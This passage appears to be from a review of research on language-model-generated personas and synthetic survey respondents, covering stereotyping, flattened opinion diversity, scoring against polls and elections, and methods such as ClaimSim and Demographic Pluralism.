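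Amidei and colleagues then changed the answers so that everyone had the highest possible psychoticism score, and left the other traits alone.

| Model | Non-binary, original | Non-binary, high psychoticism | LGBTQ+, original | LGBTQ+, high psychoticism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 88.8% | 29.9% | 94.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 96.7% | 3.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
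| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.02% | 0.4% | 0.02% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Two models made nearly all their personas non-binary, while the other three models' personas barely changed. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama may have ignored some of the altered answers, since their personas scored only about 3 out of 6 for psychoticism when retested. But 97% of the larger Llama's personas were heterosexual even though they scored 4.5, close to the 4.75 for GPT-4o's. A model can evidently portray the trait without changing the persona's gender or sexuality.

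A modest difference in psychoticism scores between real groups, if one exists, could not explain these figures. If LGBTQ+ people were twice as likely as heterosexual people to have a top score, the LGBTQ+ share of Claude's profiles should have risen from 3.2% to about 6%. For the share to reach 99.1%, they would have to be more than 3,000 times as likely.

Some of the psychoticism questions are about going one's own way instead of following rules, so the models may have associated unconventional answers with unconventional gender. This would be an extreme case of choosing a distinctive group and ignoring its size. A company that used such a model to invent difficult customers would get customers who were almost all non-binary.

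### Generated people beside real ones

In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) used real people as the baseline. They recruited 126 people from a range of American racial groups and asked each six questions, such as "Please describe your average day." GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions in the role of each participant. The prompt had four versions, ranging from one that gave only the person's race to one that also gave age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status. This produced 1,512 personas.

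The researchers used the same kind of word score as *Marked Personas*. These are some of the words that set each group's answers apart.

| Group | Generated answers | Participants' answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | atlanta, jazz, justice, resilience | skills, career, tech, friends |
| Asian | heritage, immigrant, kimchi, expectations | math, anime, games, patient |
| Hispanic | abuela, salsa, roots, arroz | god, technical, design, freedom |
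| White | midwest, hiking, town, honesty | husband, home, southern, children |

Race remained prominent in the generated answers even when the prompt included the full profile. The participants wrote mostly about work, family and what they liked.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the models' prompts opened with something like "You are a 32-year-old Black woman", while the participants were only asked to describe themselves. People who had just read a sentence about their race might also have mentioned it more. The full profiles partly address this problem because they also gave the models an occupation to write about. A better test would show the participants the same sentence.

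Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also measured diversity using the average semantic distance between answers from one group. The table gives the scores for prompts that included only race.

| Group | Generated | Participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White | 1.68 | 1.92 |
| Black | 1.39 | 1.88 |
| Hispanic | 1.19 | 1.97 |
| Asian | 1.11 | 1.86 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.10 | 1.91 |

(The published formula is a plain average of one minus cosine similarity, which could not come close to 1.9 for sets of this size. The scores must be on some other scale, so only the comparisons between them are meaningful.)

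Some of the gap in diversity between models and people is an artefact of the prompts. The 26 Asian participants had different lives, but the race-only prompt gave a model the same description every time. That can't explain why the White personas were so much more varied than the Asian ones, because their prompts also gave only race. Adding the full profiles raised the overall diversity score only from 1.62 to 1.71, compared with 1.91 for the participants.

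The study reports a second measure, novelty, as further evidence that the models exaggerate racial difference. It calculates novelty from the gap between a group's internal diversity and the diversity of the whole collection, so a group with unusually uniform answers scores high. In the generated text, ranking the five groups by novelty gives the exact reverse of ranking them by diversity, so the two results should probably count as one.

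The other two measures concern style. The generated answers used more elaborate vocabulary than the participants', with a complexity score of 1.72 against 0.66. With full profiles, the generated answers moved from one sentence to the next almost as unpredictably as the participants', scoring 1.267 against 1.276.

### Flattering stereotypes

Few of the words in these audits are insults. In *Marked Personas*, none of the words that set groups apart had negative sentiment. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found an average sentiment of 0.81 for generated Hispanic personas and 0.48 for Hispanic participants, on a scale from −1 to 1. In *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025), participants compared ten AI personas with ten written by experts in human-computer interaction who had little experience of writing personas. The participants found the AI personas clearer and more informative, but also more positive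 and stereotypical.

A positive stereotype overstates how far a favourable trait applies to a group. The main example in *Marked Personas* is resilience, which the models mentioned mostly for Black women and other women of colour. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky cite research that links the expectation that Black women will be strong to psychological distress and poor health. The stereotype also makes personas less useful for product testing, because a persona who copes with everything has no reason to report problems.

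Trying to counter stereotypes can itself lead a model to describe groups differently. In GPT-3.5's personas, "independent" was a distinguishing word only for women, and "powerful" only for Black people. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's efforts to reduce bias caused this. Mentioning independence only for women still implies that it is noteworthy in a woman.

*Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined Persona-L, a system that uses published accounts of real experiences to create personas of people with Down syndrome. Ten caregivers and professionals chatted with the personas and then gave interviews. Most of the facts were right, and the interviewees recognised details such as the checklists and visual schedules that help at school and a fondness for Taylor Swift. But the personas were constantly cheerful. "Everything has an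 exclamation point," one interviewee said, and others said the personas lacked the bad moods and frustrations of the people they knew. Several also found the answers far too long and polished.

Persona-L had a built-in stereotype detector, which scored almost perfectly in testing on stereotypes about Down syndrome. But the test contained only 34 such sentences, and GPT-4 had produced most of the examples by expanding 30 handwritten ones, so the test sentences probably resembled the training sentences. The detector also classified each sentence separately, so it could miss stereotypes that appear only across many sentences. "I love dancing" is ordinary on its own, but it becomes part of a stereotype when a persona makes many similar statements and never complains.

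The interviewees sometimes disagreed about what was stereotypical. Some thought that a job such as waiter was unrealistic for most people with Down syndrome, while others found the choice of jobs too narrow. One said that teamwork had never been a strength of anyone with Down syndrome she had worked with, which may be accurate or her own stereotype. Wu and colleagues did not interview anyone with Down syndrome. Shomir Wilson, who worked on *A Tale of Two Identities*, recommends in a Penn State article that developers check personas with the communities they portray.

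### When a group difference is real

A profile is not a stereotype just because it mentions a real difference between groups. An audit that treated every difference as a fault would give better scores to a model that made everyone the same. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang note that opinions on some topics differ greatly between groups, so a persona that a classifier can recognise is not necessarily a caricature.

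The participants in *A Tale of Two Identities* provide examples. "Math" and "anime" set the Asian participants' own answers apart, and an auditor who saw those words only in generated profiles might well flag them. (With 26 people in the group, one or two enthusiasts could also have put "anime" on the list.)

An audit can't separate real differences from stereotypes without data on how common the trait is among real members of both groups. Suppose 30% of real shopkeepers mention lost trade when asked about the car ban, compared with 10% of other people. Here are four possible generators.

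| | Shopkeepers who mention lost trade | Others who mention it | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real people | 30% | 10% | 20 |
| Generator A | 30% | 10% | 20 |
| Generator B | 90% | 10% | 80 |
| Generator C | 90% | 70% | 20 |
| Generator D | 10% | 10% | 0 |

An audit that only compared generated groups with each other would flag A, B and C and pass D. The figures for real people show that A is accurate, B stereotypes shopkeepers, and D erases a real difference. C overstates the argument equally for everyone, which is homogenisation, but it would look as bad as B if the audit only had figures for shopkeepers.

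The figures for real people and generated profiles also have to measure the same thing. An audit that counts words should compare the profiles with text that people wrote in answer to the same prompt, because everyone has a heritage but few people mention it when describing an average day. A census or survey is a suitable baseline for an audit that counts attributes such as occupation or religion.

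A model can get the direction of a gender difference right and still generate the wrong share of women. When Amidei and colleagues gave every profile the highest neuroticism score, the share of women rose from 88% to 98% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 22% to 30% for Llama 3.1 70B. They note that this agrees with research in which women score higher on neuroticism. But 98% and 30% can't both be right, and to tell which is closer we would need to know the share of women among real people with top scores.

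For matched personas, the baseline is each group's share of the real people who hold the view. An audit of the car-ban personas would check whether about 2.4% of the generated opponents are shopkeepers, as among real opponents in the city.

This baseline is expensive for rare views. A survey of 1,000 people would find about one person who holds a view shared by one in a thousand, which is too few to estimate the make-up of the group. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) instead uses test users with known profiles. A model wrote 72 of them as stereotypical, counter-stereotypical or neutral for their occupation, each with 15 attributes and three facts that the user reveals to an assistant. A tester can then compare the assistant's assumptions about the user with the rest of the profile. This can expose stereotyped guesses about individuals without a survey, but it can't show how common any trait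 is among real people.

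## Comparisons with surveys and elections

Audits of generated profiles are hard to interpret without figures for real people. Pollsters have collected such figures for thousands of questions. Researchers can give personas a poll question, count how many choose each option, and compare the shares with those in the poll. They can also compare personas' votes with election results. Most of these tests use persona-first generation, but they also matter for matched personas. Once a model has written Frank to oppose the car ban, a product team may want his answers to other questions, and those answers will come from his profile.

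### Scoring the match

A common measure is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest amount of movement that turns one distribution of answers into another. For a question with $N$ ordered options,

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\left|F_M(k) - F_H(k)\right|,$$

where $F_M(k)$ is the share of the model's answers at option $k$ or below, and $F_H(k)$ is the same share for people. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, turned this into an alignment score for a set of questions $Q$:

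$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W_q}{N_q-1}\right).$$

With two options, the distance is the difference in shares. If 60% of people and 75% of personas support the car ban, 15% of the personas would have to switch sides to match the people, so the distance is 0.15 and the score is 0.85.

When a question has more options, their order matters. Suppose everyone in the city worries "a great deal" about traffic, on a four-point scale that ends at "not at all". One model always answers "a fair amount" and another always answers "not at all". Both models have the same total variation distance from the city's answers, but their Wasserstein distances are 1 and 3, so they score 0.67 and 0.

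A model can score well without any information about the true split. An equal split among the options always scores at least 0.5, and it scores 0.90 when the true split is 60–40. The personas in the example scored 0.85, so they did worse than an equal split would have.

### OpinionQA and the variance problem

Santurkar and colleagues built the OpinionQA dataset from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in Pew polls, with separate results for 60 groups of Americans. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs by recording the probability each model gave to each option. On most topics, the models' answers differed from the public's about as much as Democrats' answers on climate change differ from Republicans'. Prompting a model to answer as a member of a group usually brought its answers modestly closer to that group's.

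One of the lowest-scoring models was text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback. It scored 0.66 to 0.72 with political groups ranging from very conservative to very liberal, and it put approval of Joe Biden above 99%. A small base model called ada scored 0.79 to 0.82 with the same groups. Ada's higher scores don't necessarily reflect more accurate information about Americans, because near-uniform answers do well on this measure. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, cites later evidence that models' answers become nearly uniform after a correction for the order and labels of the options.

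Newer models score higher, though on different questions. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) used the World Values Survey and found that GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862. Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4 scored slightly lower, and every model's score varied considerably from country to country.

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) compared the spread of synthetic and real answers as well as their averages. They gave ChatGPT the characteristics of 7,530 real respondents to the American National Election Studies, including their party and ideology, and asked it to rate groups such as Muslims, liberals and Republicans from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Every average was within one standard deviation of the real one, and the order of the groups was roughly right. But the synthetic ratings varied less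 than the real ones, especially for racial and religious groups.

Too little variation in synthetic answers can spoil a study even if researchers use them only for planning. Suppose a researcher needs to decide how many people to interview to find out whether hostility between the parties has grown since 2012. Based on the synthetic ratings, 33 partisans would be enough for a 99% chance of detecting the change. The study would actually need nearly ten times as many, based on the real ratings, because real people varied more and the real change was smaller.

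Relationships between traits and opinions were also unreliable. When Bisbee and colleagues used people's traits to predict their ratings, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly between the real and synthetic data, and about a third of those had the opposite sign. The same prompt gave different results in April and July 2023, after OpenAI had updated the model.

*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated answers with the World Values Survey in Singapore and found that the simulated answers varied less than real people's on all 27 questions. Overall, they kept about 24% of the human variance. The share was highest for the question on homosexuality, at 66% to 70%, perhaps because the models had learned that people in Singapore disagree about it.

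### Why more detail moved votes to the left

If a persona's answers vary too little, an obvious remedy is to add more biographical detail. Li and colleagues tested this with about a million personas from six open-weight models, using four tiers with increasing amounts of model-written detail.

| Tier | What the profile contains |
| --- | --- |
| Meta | Age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data |
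| Objective | Also facts such as income, education and occupation, which a model picks from fixed lists |
| Subjective | Also open-ended attributes such as political affiliation and leisure preferences |
| Descriptive | A free-form description, which a model writes from the census details |

The researchers drew 1,000 census profiles for each state and had language models expand them into personas. Then they asked each persona a multiple-choice question, such as whom it would vote for, and counted the answers.

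In the simulations of the 2024 presidential election, the bare census personas came closest to the real result. Each addition of model-written detail moved the simulated vote towards the Democrats. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the descriptive personas and voted on their behalf, every state went Democratic. That included Wyoming, where Donald Trump won about 72% of the real vote, so the error was large and not limited to close states.

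The same drift appeared in simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections, whose results were presumably in the models' training data. It also appeared when one model wrote the personas and another simulated their votes, so changing only the model that answers doesn't remove the error. But Yi-34B Chat, a model from outside the main six, leaned strongly to the right when Li and colleagues had it simulate the 2020 election.

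The researchers also wrote 20 questions on topics other than elections. As the personas gained detail, they became more likely to choose an expensive green car over a cheaper one, the humanities over science and engineering, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Nobody had put these questions to real people, so the answers show the direction of the drift but not the size of the error. To measure the error, Li and colleagues used the first 500 questions in OpinionQA, where more model-written detail also generally lowered the alignment score. The differences between tiers varied by topic.

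The wording of the profiles may help explain these results. A program that scores the tone of text rated the profiles as more positive and more subjective as the models added detail. The descriptive personas often included words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community", and rarely mentioned hardship. Li and colleagues suggest that warm, emotional profiles lead a model towards progressive answers on social issues. A persona with no money worries or grievances may also lack some of the reasons real people have for voting Republican.

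This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate tone. The subjective tier includes political affiliation, so a model that made too many of its personas Democrats would get too many Democratic votes even if the profiles were negative in tone. Counting the affiliations would show how much of the drift they explain. To test tone separately, researchers could add setbacks and complaints to the same profiles, keep the party fixed, and run the vote again.

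Adding detail to personas can therefore make them better for one use and worse for another. Life stories gave Yao's personas the most varied opinions, but varied opinions can still have the wrong average.

The kind of detail may matter more than the amount. In *MetaPersona*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) chose attributes for each task from a database of more than 11,000 published studies of people. For belief in fake headlines, for example, the attributes included how reflectively a person thinks. The method did well at simulating belief in misinformation and feelings about AI tools, compared with demographic profiles, attributes guessed by a model, and life stories. The results were mixed on whether governments should reduce income differences, and some of the simpler profiles did better.

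### Korean personas against national surveys

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, ran a similar test outside the United States with much newer models. They took 640 ready-made Korean personas, balanced by sex, age, education and region, and asked them eight policy questions. Each question offered two positions taken from a national survey on the environment or the low birth rate. The table gives the percentage choosing the first position, with OpenAI's GPT-6-sol answering for the personas.

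| Question | People | Full profile | Demographics only | No persona |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Environment before growth | 68 | 90 | 95 | 100 |
| Penalties before voluntary effort | 54 | 43 | 38 | 18 |
| Climate adaptation before energy transition | 70 | 97 | 89 | 1 |
| Renewables before recycling technology | 51 | 12 | 76 | 100 |
| Flexible work before higher leave benefit | 61 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
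| Childcare before curriculum reform | 58 | 79 | 90 | 100 |
| Tax benefits before cash support | 56 | 11 | 15 | 0 |
| Easier home loans before housing quotas | 53 | 98 | 97 | 49 |
| Average error in points | – | 31 | 30 | 41 |

Personas cut the average error from 41 points to 31. But four demographic facts were enough to achieve this, and the life stories in the full profiles added nothing. The no-persona baseline is also very weak. Real Koreans were split fairly evenly on most of these questions, so guessing 50% every time would have been wrong by about 9 points on average, while all six models that Jang and colleagues tested were wrong by 23 to 31 points.

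The personas were no better at showing how groups differed. The researchers made 110 comparisons between groups, such as whether older people favoured a position more than younger people did. GPT-6-sol's personas got the direction right in 49 cases and backwards in 51, with ties in the rest. Many of the real differences were small enough to be sampling noise, but the personas did no better on differences of more than 5 points, where they got the direction right 14 times and backwards 19 times.

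The errors remained large under other setups. Sampling the answers at a higher temperature left the average error at 31 points. Re-weighting the personas to match the environmental survey's mix of people reduced the error within groups only from 25.0 to 24.2 points. With 256 American personas and five questions from Pew surveys, the average error was 33 points. On abortion, for instance, 97% of the personas chose a position that 61% of Americans held.

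Jang and colleagues also gave the personas the original survey questions, which had up to nine options and asked for a first and second choice. On three environmental questions, two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options 4% to 8% of the time. Two personas with the same demographics did so 46% to 47% of the time. This is a clear case of flattening, and it happened even though each persona had its own life story.

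The second half of the study used a real event from 2017, when the South Korean government asked a panel of citizens whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The researchers created 498 agents from the records of real people in the first survey, giving each agent one person's age, sex, province, occupation and preferred party. Among the panel members who took a side, 57% wanted to resume construction. The six models' figures ranged from 29% to 89%, and only one was statistically indistinguishable from the panel's.

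The models did better here at identifying which groups were more in favour, and usually got the direction right when the real gap was more than 5 points. Including party preference in the records may have helped, but nuclear power is also a more familiar political divide than the choice between tax benefits and cash.

Discussion did not bring the agents closer to the panel. The real panel's support for resuming construction was about 59% before and after its three-day session. The agents discussed the question in groups of six, and with every model a majority ended up wanting to halt construction. The results were similar when the agents gave the same number of speeches without seeing one another's, so the other agents' arguments were not the main reason for the change.

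### Listing claims or perspectives before answering

Personas that give the same predictable answers may need to consider more views before they choose. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) based a method called ClaimSim on this idea in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*. For each of a person's characteristics, such as being male or having a middle level of education, the model writes five claims about a survey question from that standpoint. It then summarises the claims, noting where they agree and conflict. Finally, it reads the summaries for all the characteristics and answers as the whole person.

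The researchers simulated the answers of 100 World Values Survey participants to 16 questions about gender, politics and religion. They compared ClaimSim with a direct prompt and with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real answers, so lower is better.

| Model and topic | Direct | Chain of thought | ClaimSim |
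| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, gender | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o-mini, politics | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini, religion | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 3, gender | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 3, politics | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 3, religion | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Llama 4, gender | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Llama 4, politics | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Llama 4, religion | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

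ClaimSim spread the answers over more of the options, as intended. Yu and colleagues say that it also came closer to the real distribution in most cases. It was the best of the three methods in five of the nine rows of results, but it was the worst in the other four, and its average distance of 0.59 was slightly worse than the 0.57 for direct prompting. None of the methods was good at predicting what a particular person had answered. On gender questions, ClaimSim lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 40% to 30%.

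The problem was partly that the claims often agreed with each other. On half of the questions, they all took the same side, whatever characteristic the model had started from. For example, every group's claims supported giving governments the right to film people in public places.

Even when the claims conflicted and included a minority view, the model might not choose that view for the right person. One participant, a man born in the 1970s with a middle level of education, agreed that university matters more for a boy than for a girl. The claim for men was that boys benefit more because of society's expectations of them, while the claim for his level of education was that university is equally important for both. The model resolved the conflict by disagreeing with the statement.

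*Demographic Pluralism* avoids that choice by keeping every perspective in the final result. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, wanted to estimate how a whole country would answer a question, without using any survey answers to train or adjust the model. Their method works as follows:

1. A model picks the characteristics that matter for the question, such as religion or education. Age and gender are always among them.
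2. The program combines these into groups and estimates each group's size by multiplying the national shares. If half the country is female and a fifth is Catholic, it puts Catholic women at a tenth. A model then removes combinations that look implausible.
3. A model writes one persona for each group, followed by several different perspectives on the question that people in the group might hold.
4. For each perspective, a model gives a probability for every answer. The program averages these within each group and then across groups.

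The third step is a form of opinion-first generation inside a persona-first method. It lets people with the same background disagree without anyone having to decide which perspective belongs to which individual.

The researchers tested this on 2,088 questions from international surveys in 131 countries. They scored the results with the Jensen–Shannon distance,

$$\text{JSD} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{KL}(P_M \,\|\, \bar{P}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{KL}(P_H \,\|\, \bar{P})},$$

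where $\bar{P}$ is the average of the model's distribution and the human one. With base-2 logarithms, predicting an 87–13 split when the truth is 60–40 gives a distance of about 0.26.

| Model giving the answers | Country name only | Modular Pluralism | Demographic Pluralism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 0.322 | 0.329 | 0.287 |
| Phi 3.5 | 0.418 | 0.337 | 0.267 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.391 | 0.355 | 0.268 |
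| Qwen 3 14B | 0.408 | 0.337 | 0.276 |

Modular Pluralism, the main baseline, combines models trained on texts from different communities. Demographic Pluralism reduced the distance by 8.4% to 26.4% compared with this baseline, depending on the model and on whether the score covered all the questions or only a subset about health and the environment. With three of the four models, it also beat fine-tuning on real survey results when tested on held-out questions, but fine-tuning was clearly better with Mistral.

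The perspectives seem to be responsible for a good part of these gains. With Qwen 2.5, the researchers kept the same groups but generated only one perspective for each. On the questions where they could also check groups against individual survey records, the distance rose from 0.211 to 0.314 for whole countries and from 0.267 to 0.381 for the groups themselves. Because the distance rose for the groups too, the benefit did not come only from errors in different groups cancelling out.

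It is harder to say whether the perspectives were the right ones. Averaging several answers spreads probability over more options, which helps an overconfident model even if the extra perspectives are poor. More than half of the national results had no option above 60%, so this could have improved many of the predictions. The baselines did not include an equal split among the options, which would have shown how well spreading alone performs. Still, removing the demographic groups while keeping multiple viewpoints generally made the results worse, so the groups added something beyond variety.

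Giving every group the same weight worked slightly better than weighting the groups by size (0.268 against 0.275 for Qwen 2.5), although weighting by size should work better if the estimates for each group are accurate. Wu and colleagues found that the larger groups tended to have larger errors, so weighting by size gave the worst estimates more influence. They don't know why the larger groups had larger errors, and a pollster couldn't count on equal weights working for the next question.

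### What matching totals can hide

A model can match a country's answers with little information about the people in it. Wang gave two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the profiles of real people from 30 countries in the European Social Survey and asked the models 42 questions. With only age, gender and birth year, the typical correlation between Qwen's country averages and the real ones was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. The name alone also gave 0.52, and longer profiles did not reliably improve on that.

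Averaging the real results of neighbouring countries ranked the countries about as well, with a correlation of 0.55, and came much closer to the actual figures. Within countries, the typical correlation between simulated and real individuals was below 0.03 for both models in the main experiment. A simple regression on five demographic facts reached 0.21, so the profiles contained useful information that the models did not use.

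Some of the failures in Wang's test came from how the prompt presented the answer scale. Qwen ranked the countries backwards on 11 questions, and on 10 of these a higher number meant less of what the question asked about. The prompt had given the scale as digits without labels. When Wang added words for the two ends of the scale, most of the reversals disappeared. The typical correlation between individuals also rose, from 0.01 to 0.08 on the 22 questions in that test, though it stayed well below the regression's 0.21. A comparison between a model and a survey can therefore understate how well the model can match people's answers if the people saw a labelled card and the prompt left out the labels.

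A synthetic population can also match the total for each question but combine opinions in ways that real people don't. Suppose half the city supports both the car ban and a tax to pay for buses, and the other half opposes both. In the synthetic population, half might support only the ban and half only the tax. Both totals would be right, but no generated person would have the same pair of opinions as any real one.

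Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured this problem over 100 questions at once. They treated each person's full set of answers as a point and found the distance from each real person to the nearest generated one. They took the 95th percentile of these distances and divided it by the same figure for real people and their nearest real neighbours. A second sample of real people scores about 1, and higher scores mean the generated population misses more of the real one.

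| Source of the answers (World Values Survey, US) | Score |
| --- | --- |
| A second sample of real people | 1.00 |
| Statistical model with correlations between questions | 1.04 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the real totals | 1.16 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 |
| The same models, corrected to match the real totals | 1.13 to 1.15 |

All six language models did worse than drawing each answer separately, a method that produces people whose opinions are unrelated to one another. The comparison favours the statistical methods, which had access to the real answers. Correcting the language models' totals gave them much of the same information, but they still fell short of the statistical model with correlations. Showing the models all of a persona's earlier answers, instead of up to three, improved every score, and two models then beat the separate draws on one survey each.

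Multiple-choice answers don't record people's reasons. Frank opposes the car ban because of lost trade, and another resident might oppose it because they think the council shouldn't tell people how to travel, but both would choose the same answer. If every generated opponent has Frank's reason, the poll's percentages can be exactly right and still mislead the council into thinking that better loading bays would win opponents over.

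A question with too few options can hide which policy the personas prefer. On housing support, 98% of GPT-6-sol's Korean personas chose easier home loans when the only alternative was housing quotas for families. When given the survey's full list of options, fewer than 3% put either policy in their top two. Nearly all chose housing built specially for these families, which about a third of real respondents put in their top two.

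A model may also match a survey because its training data included the published results. It could then reproduce them without simulating anyone, and would be no help with a new question. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) tested for this by naming a survey and asking models to recall its figures. When the prompt allowed "unknown" as an answer, all 180 attempts ended in a refusal. When it required a best recollection, two models complied, with average errors of 7.1 and 7.3 points. A neutral prompt for the same figures gave errors of 7.7 and 8.8 points. The improvement suggests that the models had memorized a little of the data, but not whole tables.

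Personas may not reproduce a result even when the model can recall it. All six models Jang and colleagues used could correctly identify that the Shin-Kori panel had recommended finishing the reactors, yet their simulated panels ended up against finishing them. Giving the plant a fictional name brought no model more than 2 points closer to the real result.

The cleanest way to rule out the possibility that a model is recalling results is to have it predict something that hasn't happened yet. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic survey data with polling averages from the same day in 14 races. The synthetic data had a root mean square error of 8.3 points on the margin between the two parties, compared with 6.4 for the polling averages. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it had an interest in this result, and 14 races are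 too few to measure the difference precisely.

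## Comparisons with people's own words and judgements

A poll can show whether opponents of the car ban are as common among generated answers as among real people, but not whether they give the same reasons. To check the reasons, researchers compare generated text with what people write in their own words. They also show people a model's answer and ask whether it represents their view.

### Members of a group and outsiders who imitate them

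Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson recruited 3,200 people in the United States to answer open questions and compared their answers with those of four models. The study covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability, including combinations such as Black women. Each model wrote 100 answers per question for each identity, after a prompt such as "Speak from the perspective of a Black woman living in America."

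For each identity, the researchers had answers from members of the group, who spoke for themselves, and from outsiders, who answered as they imagined a member would (for example, a White person answering as a Black person). They removed phrases such as "as a Black person", turned every answer into a vector, and measured how far each generated answer was from the nearest answer from a member and the nearest from an outsider. If the outsiders' answers were significantly closer on average, the model was portraying the group the way outsiders do.

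They repeated the test with five other measures, including shared words and differences on a five-point scale. With four models, this gave 24 comparisons for a question about what it is like to have the identity in American society, and 48 for two political questions. The table shows in how many comparisons the models were significantly closer to outsiders.

| Identity | Living with the identity (out of 24) | Political questions (out of 48) |
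| --- | --- | --- |
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

On the political questions, the models also resembled outsiders in 27 comparisons for Generation Z and 26 for women. The six measures all use the same answers, so the 23 results out of 24 for White people are not independent, but they do show that the finding hardly depends on the measure of similarity.

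When GPT-4 wrote about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A sighted person imagining blindness might think of that, but it probably has little to do with a blind person's opinion on immigration. Wang and colleagues suggest that the effect is strongest for groups that outsiders mention more often than members do. White Americans rarely bring up their own race, and other people write a lot about non-binary people and people with impaired vision.

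The effect did not appear in annotation tasks, in which participants explained whether a message was toxic or rewrote a text to sound more positive. But members and outsiders differed least in these tasks, so there was little to detect. Even on the other questions, many of the differences between members and outsiders were not significant. A model can therefore be closer to outsiders without being much further from members.

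For nearly every identity and measure, all four models' answers also varied less than those of real people with that identity. In 100 answers on a five-point scale, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the points. When asked about life as a non-binary person, the models often wrote about other people ignoring their pronouns. A real participant described a more complicated experience, identifying as transmasculine and using both "he" and "they".

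All four models date from 2023. Wang and colleagues expect newer ones to have the same faults if companies keep training them on online text with cross-entropy loss, although that loss does not by itself cause flattening.

### Names, temperature and examples

Giving the persona a name, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of calling him "a Black man" is a partial remedy. Online text often appears beside its author's name but rarely beside the author's race. In Wang and colleagues' tests, names often moved the answers for Black men and women closer to those of real people in those groups, though not for Black men with Llama 2, and helped less for White men and women. Names can't help with the groups that the models portrayed worst on the political questions, because a name does not show that someone is non-binary or has impaired vision.

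Raising the temperature did less to increase diversity. At a temperature of 1.4, some of GPT-4's output was nonsense. Its variety of words and phrases reached the human level, but its answers still varied less than people's on the other three measures of diversity.

Newer results on creative writing are a little more encouraging. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measured what share of human responses had a close match in a set of generated responses, and what share had one in a second set of human responses of the same size. For unusual uses of an object, the second human set matched 89% of the responses. Five open models matched 21% on average at a temperature of 0.3, and 50% at 1.0.

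At the higher temperature of 1.0, the share of generated responses that were close to at least one human response fell from 97% to 92%. The second set of human responses scored only 90%, so the models at 1.0 were no more likely than people to give a response without a close human match. Yang and colleagues nevertheless treat the drop as a drawback of the higher temperature.

Singh and colleagues compared the same two temperatures and found almost no change in the average similarity of answers. Both results can be right, because a few unusual answers can match many new human responses while barely changing the average. But a use for a rope is only a few words long, so a higher temperature may add less variety to longer answers, such as opinions with reasons.

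Builders can also replace the group label with examples of how the group's members answer. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) had a base model guess these answers without surveying anyone. Their method searched for a set of answers in which each was easy to predict from the others. With these examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B predicted the most common answer among Democrats, Republicans or Independents 81.9% of the time, compared with 81.0% when the examples were the groups' real answers. Both methods clearly beat the label alone.

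This could make flattening worse. Answers that are easy to predict from one another probably come from a very typical partisan, and the test gives credit only for the group's most common answer. A model that left out Democrats who own guns would score just as well. The examples did not significantly help with independents, whose opinions are less predictable.

Developers who only want varied answers may do better to leave demographics out of their prompts. Wang and colleagues prompted the models with personality types, political leanings, star signs and short persona descriptions written by crowd workers. For every model, at least one of these gave as wide a range of answers as race, gender, age or disability did. The crowd workers' descriptions usually produced the most variety, though part of their advantage on one measure came from the models repeating details about the persona. The researchers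 did not compare these answers with people's, so the extra variety may not match how real people differ.

### Simulated partisans and inkblots

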